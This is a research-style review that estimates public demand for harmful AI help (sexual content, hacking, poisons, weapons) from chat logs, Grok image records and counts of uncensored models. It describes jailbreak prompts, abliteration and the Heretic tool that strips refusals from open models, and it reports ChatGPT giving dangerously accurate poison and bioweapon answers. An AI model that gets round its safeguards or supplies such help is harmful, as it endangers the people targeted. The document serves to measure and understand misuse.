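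That is weak evidence that demand survives refusals, because other things changed at about the same time. The GPT-4 chatbot was offline from July to October 2023, so the models available to visitors changed just after the update, and the visitors may have changed too. Short-term swings are also a problem, since Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical kind of failure in ChatGPT varied more during one model's deployment than between one model and the next.

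The released data would support a better test. Researchers could take the addresses that sent flagged messages before June 27 and follow them afterwards. If refusals suppress demand, the same addresses should keep visiting but send fewer flagged messages. If refusals drive people away, those addresses should disappear faster than others. If refusals make people try harder, those addresses should send more flagged messages per visit, with more rewording. Changes in IP addresses would blur the results, but they would affect the comparison group too.

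Even this test would miss people once they leave. Someone tired of refusals can download an uncensored model and run it at home, where no outside log records their requests. The number of people who have done this is unknown. They are likely to be more determined than average, more worried about being watched, or both, so their departure probably removes a disproportionate share of harmful requests from the logs. For example, the 211 users of Narotica were only 0.1% of WildChat's users, but if they had moved to a private model, the log would have lost 40% of its recorded uses of the seven jailbreak prompts.

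This bias has probably grown since 2023. Then, someone who wanted good erotic fiction or competent code had a strong reason to put up with ChatGPT's refusals, because the models they could run themselves were much worse. Open-weight models are now much better, and thousands of uncensored versions are free to download. A fall in flagged messages on a mainstream service could now mean that fewer people want harmful help, or that the people who want it most have left.

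## Sexual content and roleplay

Sexual text accounts for 88.51% of the user turns that OpenAI's tool flagged in WildChat, so how to interpret the headline rate depends largely on what those messages contain. Most appear to be requests for stories. The label "sexual" can cover both erotic stories about invented adults and content that victimizes a real person, such as a faked nude of a classmate.

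### Fiction and erotica in WildChat

In *AI Fiction in the Wild*, Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh classified the 573,453 English conversations in the original WildChat. They first set aside conversations containing terms such as "python" or "cover letter", which suggest other kinds of task. OpenAI's o4-mini model then read the first three exchanges of each remaining conversation and decided whether the user wanted fiction, fanfiction (stories that borrow characters or settings from existing works) or sexually explicit material. A conversation could receive several labels. The last row of the table uses WildChat's own moderation labels instead:

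| Label | Share of all English conversations | Share of fiction conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Fiction | 34% | 100% |
| Fanfiction | 17% | 49% |
| Explicit | 10% | 27% |
| Flagged by either moderation classifier | 17% | 35% |

About 90% of the explicit conversations (52,231 of 57,724) were fiction. Fiction also made up 71% of the conversations in which a moderation classifier flagged anything. The classifiers flagged 35% of fiction conversations but only 7% of the rest. At least 15,500 of the flagged fiction conversations had no "explicit" label. Some of these were probably violent, and others may have turned sexual after the third exchange, where o4-mini's input ended.

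The label is useful for studying demand because it records what people asked for. A conversation counted as explicit even if the chatbot refused the request.

The 10% estimate is probably too low. The three researchers labelled 300 random conversations by hand and compared their labels with o4-mini's. When o4-mini labelled a conversation explicit, it was right 84% of the time, but it found only 69% of the explicit conversations. Correcting for both kinds of error raises the total to about 70,000, or 12% of English conversations. The correction is rough because a sample of 300 would contain only about 35 explicit conversations.

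Two percent of the fiction users produced more than 80% of the fiction conversations. If the study's estimate of 10,082 users refers to fiction users, that is about 200 people, averaging more than 750 conversations each. The most prolific of them started nearly the same story thousands of times, in which a pregnant schoolgirl from the video game *Doki Doki Literature Club!* goes into labour. Characters from that game appear in 11.5% of all fiction conversations, but the game ranks much lower in a sample with one conversation per user.

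The paper doesn't report how concentrated the erotica was among users. If it was nearly as concentrated as the rest of the fiction, the share of WildChat flagged as sexual mostly reflects the tastes of a few hundred people.

Company reports are little help in checking this. Gupta and colleagues note that recent usage reports from OpenAI and Anthropic don't mention erotic content, although the companies may have counted it under a broader category such as content creation.

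### Roleplay on OpenRouter

The OpenRouter data shows that demand for fiction extends beyond one free website. Aubakirova and colleagues found that roleplay made up about 52% of the tokens that open-weight models processed in mid-to-late 2025, while programming made up 15–20%. They suggest that people choose open models for roleplay partly because these models tend to have fewer content filters. But closed models handled about 42% of roleplay tokens by late 2025, so many people were content to roleplay with a model that refuses some requests.

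The study also breaks roleplay down by topic, this time for open and closed models together. Nearly 60% of roleplay tokens were in the category for roleplaying games, 15.6% in one for writers' resources, and 15.4% in one for adult content. The adult share may be much higher on open models alone. Multiplying 15.4% by roleplay's 52% share of open-weight use gives 8%, which may therefore greatly underestimate how much open-weight use is adult content.

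The 15.4% figure may be too low even for the mixture of models it describes. The software that assigned topics read at most the first 1,000 characters of a prompt. Roleplay prompts often open by describing the setting and the cast, so the software could label a story that becomes explicit later as a game.

Token counts also distort how many people appear to want something. A language model processes each request separately, so the frontend normally resends the whole conversation with each new message, and OpenRouter counts the resent text again. If every message and reply is 200 tokens long, fifty separate questions and their answers use 20,000 tokens, while one chat with fifty exchanges uses 510,000. In general, a chat with n exchanges uses (n + 1)/2 times as many tokens as n separate questions, unless the frontend trims older messages.

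Counting tokens inflates roleplay compared with quick questions, but not necessarily compared with programming, where users often send large amounts of code. Programming requests on OpenRouter averaged three to four times as many tokens as general ones, so counting requests instead could make roleplay look even bigger relative to programming.

Roleplay's share would probably be much smaller if measured by users instead of tokens. If each roleplayer used 20 times as many tokens as each other user, roleplayers would need to be only about 5% of users to produce 52% of the tokens. The 20 is hypothetical, and the real figure would be hard to get from OpenRouter's records because one account may belong to an app with thousands of users.

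### Invented adults, invented children and real people

Sexual fiction about adults is legal in the United States and the United Kingdom unless it is obscene. Under the American test, from *Miller v. California* (1973), a work is obscene only if it appeals to a "prurient" interest in sex, describes sex in a patently offensive way, and lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. In England and Wales, the Obscene Publications Act 1959 covers writing that would tend to "deprave and corrupt" its likely readers. The offence is publishing such writing, so a person can write an obscene story and keep it to themselves without committing it. A company may have good reasons to ban erotica, such as the presence of children on its service, but a request for erotica doesn't suggest that the user wants to hurt anyone.

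The legal status of sexual text about invented children is less clear. American federal law defines child pornography as visual material, which excludes written stories, but prosecutors have occasionally used obscenity law against people who published them. In Britain, the Protection of Children Act 1978 covers photographs and images that look like photographs, and the Coroners and Justice Act 2009 adds drawings and cartoons. Stories come under the Obscene Publications Act 1959, and it is unclear whether a story that a chatbot writes for one private reader counts as published. The Serious Crime Act 2015 does make it a crime to possess written advice on how to abuse children sexually.

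Scholars disagree about how much harm this kind of fiction does, and most of the argument has been about images. Some think it can reinforce a sexual interest in children or make abuse seem normal, while others think it may give some people a substitute for abuse. Diamond, Jozifkova and Weiss reported in 2011 that recorded child sexual abuse fell in the Czech Republic during a period when possessing child pornography was legal. That is weak evidence, since a national crime rate can fall for many reasons. In 2002 the US Supreme Court struck down a ban on computer-generated images that involved no real child, calling the link to actual abuse "contingent and indirect". The philosopher Neil Levy argued the same year that such images are objectionable even if they lead to no abuse, because they eroticise inequality.

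None of this settles the question for chatbots, which reply in character and let the user direct the story. UpGuard's and Permiso's records show that some people use uncensored services for roleplay about child abuse, but they don't show whether the roleplay makes those people more or less dangerous.

When sexual content depicts real people, the harm depends much less on disputed psychology. A sexual story about a real person may stay private, or the writer may use it to harass or blackmail that person. A realistic sexual image is usually worse, because making it without consent is already a violation and because other people may believe it is real.

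The law reflects this difference. In the United States, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The act doesn't generally cover making an image of an adult and keeping it private. UK law goes further and bans making as well as sharing intimate images without the person's consent, including AI-generated ones, according to the media regulator Ofcom, cited in Newswav's *'Abusive' AI undressing trend is taking over X*. In England and Wales, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 also makes it an offence to ask for such an image of an adult, so the prompt itself may be a crime. Both countries ban realistic sexual images of real children, whether photographed or computer-generated.

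### Grok's public images

The largest public record of people asking AI for sexual images of others comes from Grok. Its maker, xAI, also owns the social network X, where users can reply to somebody's photo and ask Grok to alter it. Grok's account then posts the result publicly. In late December 2025, X introduced a one-click editing feature, and Elon Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Over the next nine days, Grok posted more than 4.4 million images, 14 times as many as in the nine days before (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026, *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, *The New York Times*).

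Three groups measured how many of these images were sexual. The research group AI Forensics collected images around New Year without filtering for content (Bouchaud, 2026, *Grok Unleashed*). Conger and colleagues ran two AI models over 525,000 images, one to find women and one to judge whether the image was sexual, and checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate used an AI tool to classify a random sample from 4.6 million images (*Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children*, 2026).

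In a later study, *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) looked at both requests and the resulting images. They used ten accounts to visit Grok's replies page at random times each day and save the latest conversations, and kept those in which Grok had produced an image. A model that reads both text and pictures flagged 2,643 cases in which a user had apparently asked for intimate imagery of a real person and received it. A human reader confirmed 1,526 of them.

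| Count | Dates | Sample | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | Dec 25 – Jan 1 | 20,000 images | People in minimal attire | 53% |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | Dec 29 – Jan 8 | 20,000 images | Realistic sexualised people, including people in swimwear | 65% |
| Conger and colleagues | Jan 1 – 7 | 525,000 images | Sexualised women | At least 41% |
| Fontana and colleagues | Feb 19 – Mar 27 | 50,041 conversations | Intimate imagery of real people that a user explicitly requested | 3.05% |

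The first three shares are high partly because the definitions are broad. The Center for Countering Digital Hate counted an ordinary bikini picture as sexualised. It didn't have the prompts or original photos, so it couldn't tell whether the person was real, had consented, or was already wearing the bikini. Its 65% is therefore a poor estimate of how often users asked Grok to violate somebody, though many users clearly did. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that 95% of the messages mentioning Grok were replies to other people's posts, and Conger and colleagues describe users asking it to undress women and children in real photos.

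The Center also found 101 sexualised images of likely children in its sample, from which it estimated a total of about 23,000 over the 11 days. Sampling error alone could put the total between about 19,000 and 28,000. Judging age from a picture adds uncertainty, although reviewers checked by hand that the people shown were clearly under 18.

Fontana's 3.05% is much lower because the team used a narrower definition and because Grok had changed. X limited image creation on Grok's account to paying users on January 8 or 9, and a week later it announced a block on images of real people in revealing clothing. AI Forensics found that the share of images showing people in minimal attire fell from about half to below 10% by January 13–14. This is a better before-and-after comparison than 65% versus 3.05% because AI Forensics measured the same category both times.

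The fall doesn't show that people stopped asking, because requests that Grok refused without posting an image don't appear in any of the four shares. Some users may have moved to Grok's own app and website, which X's restrictions didn't cover and where AI Forensics reports that Grok could produce far more explicit images. Sexual use of Grok as a whole appears to be very common. Bell (2026), in *The most popular Grok feature is, apparently, exactly what you think*, relays a report that such uses account for "well over half" of its traffic. According to 24matins' *Grok* (2026), that report came from The Information, a technology news site, and relied on two former xAI employees. The figure combines erotic roleplay with pornography, so it provides little evidence about abuse.

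In September 2026, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection found that Grok was still generating banned content despite X's restrictions (Hutchinson, 2026, *X continues to host CSAM content*). In November, two American attorneys general sued several of Musk's companies over the sexualised images (Scripps News, 2026, *Lawsuits allege Musk's Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity*).

Fontana and colleagues counted the users behind Grok's 1,526 confirmed cases. There were 839, or 4.2% of everyone in the data who had asked for an image. About a fifth of these users had more than one case, and that group accounted for 56.2% of all cases. The cases were far less concentrated among a few users than fiction was in WildChat. But the team saw only a sample of Grok's conversations, so some users with one recorded case had probably made other requests.

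Many of the requests would look harmless in a text log. Users asked Grok to open the top two buttons of a shirt, make a dress transparent, or copy a costume from a second picture. A text-only classifier could let many of them through because the abuse depends on whose photo is attached.

Consent is also hard to establish from the record. In 57 of the confirmed cases, users presented themselves as the person in the picture. Excluding these cases lowers the rate to 2.94%, but some of those users may have lied, and some people pictured in the other cases may have consented. About 23% of the targets appeared to be private individuals, but this figure is unreliable because the model that sorted targets by public role was right only 52% of the time.

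The January surge suggests that demand for harmful help can grow, and isn't simply a fixed amount held back by refusals. Tools for undressing people in photos existed long before, but most of Grok's users had presumably never tried one. A free button, a famous example and seeing others join in seem to have drawn in many people who wouldn't have looked for a specialist tool. They also made these requests in public, though perhaps often under a pseudonym. An audience may encourage some people to commit this kind of abuse more than it deters others.

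### How much of the sexual flagged rate is harmful demand

Writing erotica about invented adults doesn't give anyone a harmful capability. Nine in ten explicit conversations in WildChat were fiction, so most of the conversations flagged as sexual there probably don't belong in an estimate of demand for harmful help. The sexual requests that do belong are those to sexualise real people without their consent, make sexual images of children, or help with grooming or sexual blackmail. Sexual text about invented children should be counted separately, because people who think it leads to abuse would include it and others would not.

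Nobody has measured these parts in WildChat. The 5,493 explicit conversations that weren't fiction, about 1% of the English total, could include grooming and blackmail, but they may mostly be questions about sex and health. The fiction also needs checking because it includes stories about real people, though a famous name alone doesn't make a story harmful. For example, one user put the actor Matthew Broderick into more than 200 conversations, including fake news articles and time-travel plots.

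OpenAI's tool labelled 5.35% of WildChat's user turns as sexual. Even if one in twenty of those sought something harmful, which is a generous guess, they would make up about 0.27% of all user turns, well below the 0.7% that the tool flagged only for other reasons. The proportion can be far higher for image tools, as the requests to Bouchaud and Semenzin's decoys suggest.

Researchers could replace the one-in-twenty figure with a measurement. They could read 1,000 randomly chosen sexual turns from the full WildChat release and note whether each involved a real person, a child or a practical plan. If the share were 5%, a sample of that size would measure it to within about 1.4 percentage points. They would still undercount turns involving children in the later release, which leaves out conversations flagged for sexual content involving minors.

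## Requests for help with crime, hacking and weapons

OpenAI's moderation tool flagged about 0.7% of WildChat's user turns solely for reasons other than sexual content. The tool had no category for advice on wrongdoing, so this figure does not measure requests for help with crime. Researchers who want to count those requests have to search the text again, and few have done so.

How much researchers can learn from public logs depends on the crime. WildChat contains enough questions about computer security to sort them by purpose. Requests for help with biological weapons are so rare that a log of a million conversations could easily contain none.

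### Crime in the existing labels

The old label closest to crime is violence, which covers depictions of violence. The violent conversations that Zheng and colleagues counted in LMSYS-Chat-1M could therefore include a battle scene or a summary of a murder trial as well as a threat. Zeng and colleagues found that many visitors to the site where those conversations were collected were testing the models, so even an outright request for help with an attack may have been a test.

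OpenAI's newer tool, which has "illicit" labels, is free for developers, so anyone could run it over the full WildChat release. Nobody seems to have published the results.

*sharetrawl*, the collection of chats that people shared publicly, does have labels for several kinds of crime. A cheap language model read 243,997 conversations and passed on any that looked even slightly suspicious. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, then scored those from 0 to 100 and assigned categories. A score of 50 or more counted as flagged:

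| Category | Flagged conversations | Share of all scored |
|---|---|---|
| Illicit | 1,099 | 0.45% |
| Violence | 503 | 0.21% |
| Cyber | 483 | 0.20% |
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear | 326 | 0.13% |

A conversation can have several labels, so between 1,099 and 2,411 conversations, or 0.5% to 1% of the total, fall into at least one of these categories.

These shares don't measure how many people wanted help. A student's questions about nerve gas, a thriller plot and a real attempt to make the gas could all be counted in the last row. No human has checked the labels, but one person could read all 326 weapons conversations in a few days and note which showed curiosity, which were fiction and which seemed serious. We would probably learn more from that than from another automated scan.

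*sharetrawl* has no separate category for drugs or fraud. The 6,807 conversations labeled "deception" may include scams, but the label could also cover conversations in which a chatbot misled its user. The public evidence on drugs consists of isolated prompts, such as the requests for methamphetamine instructions that reached Elzer's decoy servers. Nobody appears to have published a count of drug or fraud requests in WildChat or LMSYS-Chat-1M.

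Such a count should be feasible. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 helped with non-violent wrongdoing in 11.4 of every 100,000 ChatGPT replies. If people in WildChat asked for such help only that often, its 2.64 million user turns would contain about 300 requests, enough for a rough breakdown by type of crime.

### Security and privacy questions in WildChat

In *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild*, Kim, Wu and colleagues (2026) made the most careful search of WildChat for one area of crime, although they mainly wanted to know how well chatbots answer security and privacy questions. They took the English prompts from the standard version of WildChat-4.8M, which leaves out conversations classed as toxic, and removed duplicates, prompts longer than 7,000 characters and prompts that opened with familiar jailbreak wording. From the remaining 1.7 million, a panel of three language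 models picked out 14,727 (0.9%) that concerned digital security or privacy. On a test set of 500 prompts, the panel found 86% of the security and privacy prompts, and 98% of its picks were correct.

Another model sorted the 14,727 prompts into nine topics. The researchers read 50 prompts from each topic and grouped them by what the user wanted. The last three columns show how many of each 50 fell into three of the groups:

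| Topic | Prompts in WildChat | General knowledge | Defensive | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network and system security | 4,847 | 24 | 6 | 0 |
| Application and data security | 4,552 | 23 | 12 | 0 |
| System compromise and exploitation | 3,147 | 17 | 3 | 11 |
| Accounts and authentication | 2,442 | 16 | 5 | 3 |
| Data privacy and ethics | 2,239 | 14 | 1 | 2 |
| Social engineering (scams and phishing) | 1,960 | 9 | 21 | 4 |
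| Emerging technologies | 1,132 | 33 | 1 | 3 |
| Platform policy and enforcement | 377 | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| Online harassment and safety | 336 | 9 | 4 | 5 |

In a third of the 450 prompts, users asked for general knowledge, such as the meaning of a technical term or the answer to an exam question. Another 46 prompts were about the chatbot itself, including some in which users tried to get an API key, the code that gives a program access to an AI service. Most of the rest involved appeals against account bans, other personal troubles, or writing and coding tasks.

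Only 31 of the sampled prompts (6.9%) asked for help with something harmful. Every topic contributed 50 prompts regardless of its size, so this share isn't an estimate for WildChat as a whole. Weighting the topics by size lowers it to about 5.7%, or roughly 850 of the 14,727 prompts. The number could be nearer 1,200 if harmful prompts seldom belong to more than one topic. Harmful security requests would then make up between one in 2,000 and one in 1,400 of the prompts the panel searched.

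The estimated total has a wide margin of error. More than half of it comes from system compromise, where 11 of the 50 sampled prompts were harmful, which is compatible with a true share anywhere from 13% to 35%.

"Harmful" also covers very different requests here. One user wanted to gather information about a contact without that person knowing, which could be the start of stalking. Another wanted to open a private browsing window that an employer had disabled. Kim and colleagues counted both, though few people would include the second in an estimate of demand for crime. Even current language models give different verdicts on this sort of request. When the researchers had Llama 4 answer questions about getting around platforms' rules ten times each, one judge model flagged improper help in one of ten runs, another in three and a third in five.

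Some requests came with an innocent explanation. One person asked for a list of browser exploits in the role of a security consultant, and another wanted to build a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) "for educational purposes". Either explanation could be true, but an attacker would also have reason to give it.

The scams row shows why counting topics instead of requests is misleading. A search of WildChat for "phishing" would find far more people defending themselves against it than attempting it. In 18 of the 50 prompts, the user wanted a reply that would waste a scammer's time. The example Kim and colleagues quote reads like a template, so a few users may have sent many of these prompts, but the study doesn't count users.

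These figures mostly exclude fiction, because the panel had instructions to reject creative writing and roleplay that had no security purpose. The filters for toxic text and jailbreaks probably also removed some of the most openly malicious requests. The count of 850 therefore probably understates the number of harmful security requests in the full WildChat release, although it includes many petty ones.

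### Poisons and biological weapons in ChatGPT

The best-known figure on requests for help with weapons comes from a provider's private records. On July 25, 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that hundreds of people around the world had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons and biological weapons. The newspaper's sources included researchers who study biological weapons and current and former employees of AI companies, according to *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026).

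Summaries of the article disagree about when the requests were made. Pearl dates them to "last summer", meaning the summer of 2025. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* dates them to the period "since last summer", and CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026) places them after an upgrade of ChatGPT that summer. A single case supports the longer period. *“부모 살해할 거야” 독극물 제조법 묻자 술술… AI의 섬뜩한 친절* (김, 2026), in South Korea's *Segye Ilbo* newspaper, describes a user who asked early in 2026 how to make the poison ricin and wrote that it was for killing their parents. The count therefore most likely covers about a year, from the summer of 2025 to the summer of 2026.

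It is less clear exactly what OpenAI detected. Pearl notes that the *Journal* strongly implies the requests came from real use rather than testing, but doesn't fully explain how they were discovered. Experts in biology and terrorism later reviewed the exchanges and judged some of ChatGPT's answers dangerously accurate. Employees thought a high school biology student could have followed some of them.

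OpenAI told the newspaper that most of the requests concerned poisons. This matters for estimates of catastrophic risk because a poisoner usually targets one person or a few, whereas a contagious pathogen could kill people far from the attacker. If there were 500 users, fewer than 250 would have asked mainly about biological weapons. The split also depends on definitions, since the treaty against biological weapons covers some poisons, such as ricin.

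OpenAI banned the users but didn't notify the authorities, which American law doesn't require. The company told the *Journal* that it contacts the police when it judges a danger credible and real, and that it can identify and disrupt attempts to get harmful biological information. A user's stated plan to kill their parents seems like a strong reason to contact the police, though someone testing ChatGPT's limits might write the same thing. CybersecAsia mentions the same uncertainty about similar requests to other companies' chatbots.

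It is also unclear whether the public figure counts users or queries. Most summaries refer to hundreds of users, but 이 (2026), in *챗GPT, 생물학 무기·독극물 제조법 술술…“고교 지식만 있어도 따라 한다*, an article in South Korea's *Electronic Times*, refers to hundreds of queries. If the article is right, there were fewer people than requests, perhaps many fewer.

CybersecAsia describes a surge in such queries after the upgrade. More people may have asked because ChatGPT had become more useful, but OpenAI may also have been looking harder. Outsiders can't separate the two effects without knowing how closely OpenAI monitored such requests before and after the upgrade. According to The Decoder, OpenAI had classed its new model, GPT-5, as high-risk that summer because it might help people with little education create biological hazards, then lowered the rating in the fall.

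### How rare is one in a million?

ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users in October 2025. If "hundreds" means 200 to 900 people, OpenAI noticed between 0.25 and 1.1 users per million asking for this kind of help. The true rate is somewhat lower, because more people use a service at some point in a year than in a single week, but one per million is a convenient round figure.

The weapons label in *sharetrawl* gives about 1,340 conversations per million, more than a thousand times the previous figure. The two must measure different things, since the *sharetrawl* figure counts shared conversations that a language model filed under weapons, while the previous figure counts people whose requests alarmed a company. Anyone who quotes a rate for "weapons requests" should say which of these it resembles, because that choice affects the rate more than any correction for classifier error.

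If one user in a million were such a user, WildChat's 204,736 IP addresses would include 0.2 of them on average, and the chance of finding at least one would be about 18%. A log would need about three million users to have a 95% chance of containing at least one. Measuring the rate to within 20% either way would take roughly a hundred such users, which would require a log of about 100 million users.

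Suppose someone read all of WildChat and found no such request. It would be tempting to conclude that these requests don't occur among people like WildChat's visitors. Statisticians use the rule of three to work out how much a result of zero actually rules out. If a share p of people make the request, the chance that none of n independent people do is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

The chance of finding no cases falls to 5% when np is about 3, because e⁻³ is about 0.05. If we find no cases among n people, we can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/n. For WildChat, 3/204,736 is about 15 per million, so a complete search that found nothing would still be compatible with a rate fifteen times the one inferred from ChatGPT.

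Finding one case would also leave the rate very uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 0.1 to 27 per million.

The rule also applies to samples used to look for rarer kinds of harm. Kim and colleagues found no harmful prompts among 50 on network security, so by this rule the harmful share could still be as high as 6%, or about 290 of the 4,847 prompts on that topic. In *sharetrawl*, the stronger model rechecked 2,000 of the 151,783 conversations that the cheap model had rejected, and flagged one. That implies about 76 missed flags, which is few compared with the 14,998 found. The recheck is much less reassuring about weapons, because even if the one flagged conversation had nothing to do with them, the rule gives an upper limit of about 230 missed weapons conversations, compared with 326 in the published count.

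These limits assume that the search finds every real case. If it finds only a share s of them, the limit becomes 3/(n × s), so a search that misses half of them raises WildChat's limit to 29 per million. The search would also produce false alarms, which for anything this rare would greatly outnumber the real cases until somebody read the results and removed them.

The rule also applies only if n is a number of people. The later WildChat release has 1.83 million addresses after filtering, which would lower the limit to 1.6 per million if each address were a separate person. But Hicke and Tomlinson treat their own user-level results with caution, and if only a quarter of the addresses were separate people, the limit would be 6.6 per million. The addresses also come from the standard version, which may omit some of the requests in question.

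A larger log would solve the problem of sample size but would still be biased. OpenAI's figure is a minimum for the number of ChatGPT users who asked, since it includes only those OpenAI noticed. ChatGPT also refuses many such requests and OpenAI bans people who make them, so some people will have held back. If OpenAI noticed half of those who asked, and nine in ten of those who wanted to ask held back, a figure of one per million would mean that 20 per million wanted to ask. Both fractions are unknown and could easily be more extreme.

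ChatGPT's behaviour during that year makes the figure even harder to interpret. The Decoder relays that executives, worried about blocking health researchers, told staff the models shouldn't refuse too often. People who got an answer may have asked more questions and so been easier to notice than people who left after an immediate refusal.

But the figure may well be too high as a count of would-be killers. Crime writers, worried parents, students and people testing whether a chatbot will answer all ask about poisons. OpenAI presumably left out the most obviously innocent, but it hasn't published its criteria. The public accounts don't show how many of the hundreds had a victim in mind.

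### Demand for help with hacking

A log is more likely to show demand for help with hacking than with biological weapons, because far more people have a reason to ask about hacking. The motive is often money, and the attacker needs no laboratory or materials. Working malicious code is also much closer to a finished crime than a description of a toxin is. Kim and colleagues' sample is consistent with this, with hundreds of harmful security requests in a log that would probably contain no requests for a biological weapon.

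Serious attackers can be very hard to recognise. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) argues that they use chatbots mostly for basic tasks, such as answering technical questions, fixing faulty code and explaining known weaknesses in software. Benchmarks often test models with requests that announce a crime, which real attackers have little reason to send. A filter tuned on such benchmarks would probably catch people who are only pretending to be criminals but often miss real attackers.

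Kim and colleagues' method has the same gap. They told the panel to reject purely technical requests, such as writing code or configuring software, unless the user expressed a security or privacy concern. That was sensible for a study of security advice, but it excludes the routine questions a competent attacker would ask. The panel also judged each prompt on its own. This makes little difference for ordinary questions, since only 10 of the 171 security prompts checked depended on the surrounding conversation, but it could matter a great deal when someone splits an attack into harmless-looking pieces.

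Evidence from victims suggests that demand for this kind of help is now substantial. On November 24, 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), the agency thought the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not a new kind of attack. Ordinary good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks the agency had seen.

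A rise in attacks isn't the same as a rise in the number of people who want to attack:

number of attacks = number of attackers × attacks per attacker

If an agent let each person try ten times as many targets, there would be ten times as many attacks with no new attackers. The agency describes attacks as faster and cheaper, which suggests that at least part of the growth came from more attacks per person. Cheaper attacks may also draw in newcomers, as Grok's one-click editing seems to have done for sexual images, but the two effects can't be separated using an attack count alone.

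The agency's account also helps explain why the public logs contain so few requests for hacking help. The attackers were pairing automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to commercial ones. Neither method leaves outsiders much to study, and sellers who market chatbots to criminals don't publish their users' chats either. OpenAI's records at least provide a minimum for demand related to biological weapons, but a mainstream provider may see a shrinking and unrepresentative part of the demand for hacking help.

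AI agents make requests hard to count even when they are logged. A person may type one instruction, and the agent then sends the model thousands of messages about scanning, logging in and reading files. Counting turns would give that person more weight than a thousand curious students, while counting users would make them a single case. Most of the messages would also look like a system administrator's work. WildChat's chats are brief and contain almost no activity of this kind.

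WildChat also ends in July 2025, more than a year before the rise that the British agency describes. *sharetrawl* includes 104,778 conversations from 2026 and gains more every week, so its maintainers could track the proportion of conversations labeled "cyber" on each service month by month. If that proportion stayed flat while attacks rose, the growth probably came from existing attackers with better tools or from people who never share their chats. If the proportion rose, researchers would still have to read the conversations, because news of attacks also prompts worried people to ask how to protect themselves.

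## Downloads, apps and paid services as indirect evidence

People who run an uncensored model privately usually download it from Hugging Face. Others build apps on these models or pay for a service that claims to use one. Researchers have counted the models, downloads, apps and, where they could, customers. These counts are good evidence of what is available and how fast supply is growing, but weak evidence of how many people want harmful help.

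### How many uncensored models there are

Recent counts of uncensored models on Hugging Face range from about 6,000 to 12,000, mainly because researchers define "uncensored" differently. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* searched models' names, tags and descriptions for words such as "uncensored", "jailbreak" and "roleplay". Searching for "roleplay" can include models that nobody altered to stop refusals. SiliconANGLE's *Criminal AI tool Kriminal is mostly just Grok with a jailbreak* (2026) reports a narrower count by ThreatDown, the business arm of the security company Malwarebytes. That count included only models that their publishers labeled as uncensored or something similar.

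In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) also looked for models without such a label. They gathered 17,104 models and 1,309 training datasets and mapped which ones derived from which. People had already classified some of these as censored or uncensored, and a neural network used the links to classify the rest. For example, the network would probably classify a model trained on a dataset of toxic answers as uncensored, even if the model's description didn't mention refusals.

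| Count | Date | What counted | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | July 2025 | Models without safeguards, including some that never had any | 11,598 |
| *Uncensored AI in the Wild* | September 2025 | Models matching a list of keywords | 8,608 |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | Uncensored models, copies, merged models and datasets published since January 2024 | 12,360 |
| NPR | May 2026 | Abliterated models | Over 6,000 |
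| ThreatDown, via SiliconANGLE | July 2026 | Models with labels such as "uncensored" | 6,644 |

Comparisons that use one definition throughout show that uncensored models have become more common, although the numbers above, read as a trend, would suggest that they became much rarer in the year to July 2026. There were about 600 abliterated models in 2024, compared with the 6,000 that NPR reports. Abliteration finds the pattern of internal activity that accompanies a refusal, then edits the weights so that the model can no longer produce that pattern.

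10a Labs found a similar surge. People published about 89 original uncensored models a month until November 2025, and about 338 a month over the next four and a half months. The increase coincided with the release of Heretic, a tool by Philipp Emanuel Weidmann that reduces abliteration to a single command. Models made with Heretic made up 54% of new original models in early 2026.

This surge mostly shows that uncensored models became easier to make. A tool like Heretic would increase the number of models even if nobody new wanted to use one. Of the accounts that made uncensored models, 61% published only one. Counts of listings also grow when people repackage existing models. 10a Labs found an average of 2.4 compressed copies of each original, which are easier to run on a home computer.

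### Compliance before and after alteration

Altered models answer most requests that unaltered models refuse. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* tested 20 altered models and five unaltered ones on 50 unsafe prompts, and found compliance rates of 80.0% and 19.2% respectively. GPT-5 judged the replies and agreed with the researcher's labels on 99.3% of a sample of 300. When asked directly for harmful instructions, such as a phishing script aimed at elderly people, the unaltered models almost never complied, while the altered ones did so more than 75% of the time.

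The overall rates are harder to interpret because some prompts cover things that only certain governments object to, such as a poem praising Tibetan independence. Also, most of the altered models didn't derive from any of the five unaltered ones, so part of the gap could come from other differences between the models.

Lin and colleagues made a closer before-and-after comparison. They gave 55 harmful prompts to a sample of uncensored models and to the models from which those derived:

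| How people made the uncensored model | Compliance of the starting model | Compliance of the result |
|---|---|---|
| Further training on uncensored data | 20.6% | 77.6% |
| Abliteration | 12.5% | 68.0% |
| Merging several models | 62.5% | 65.8% |
| Compression | 71.9% | 68.1% |

Merging and compression changed little because most of the starting models were already uncensored. The test counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as compliance, so a rambling non-answer would have counted. But abliteration also raised GPT-4o's average harmfulness rating of the replies from 1.5 to 4.3 on a five-point scale, so the models weren't merely avoiding the stock phrases.

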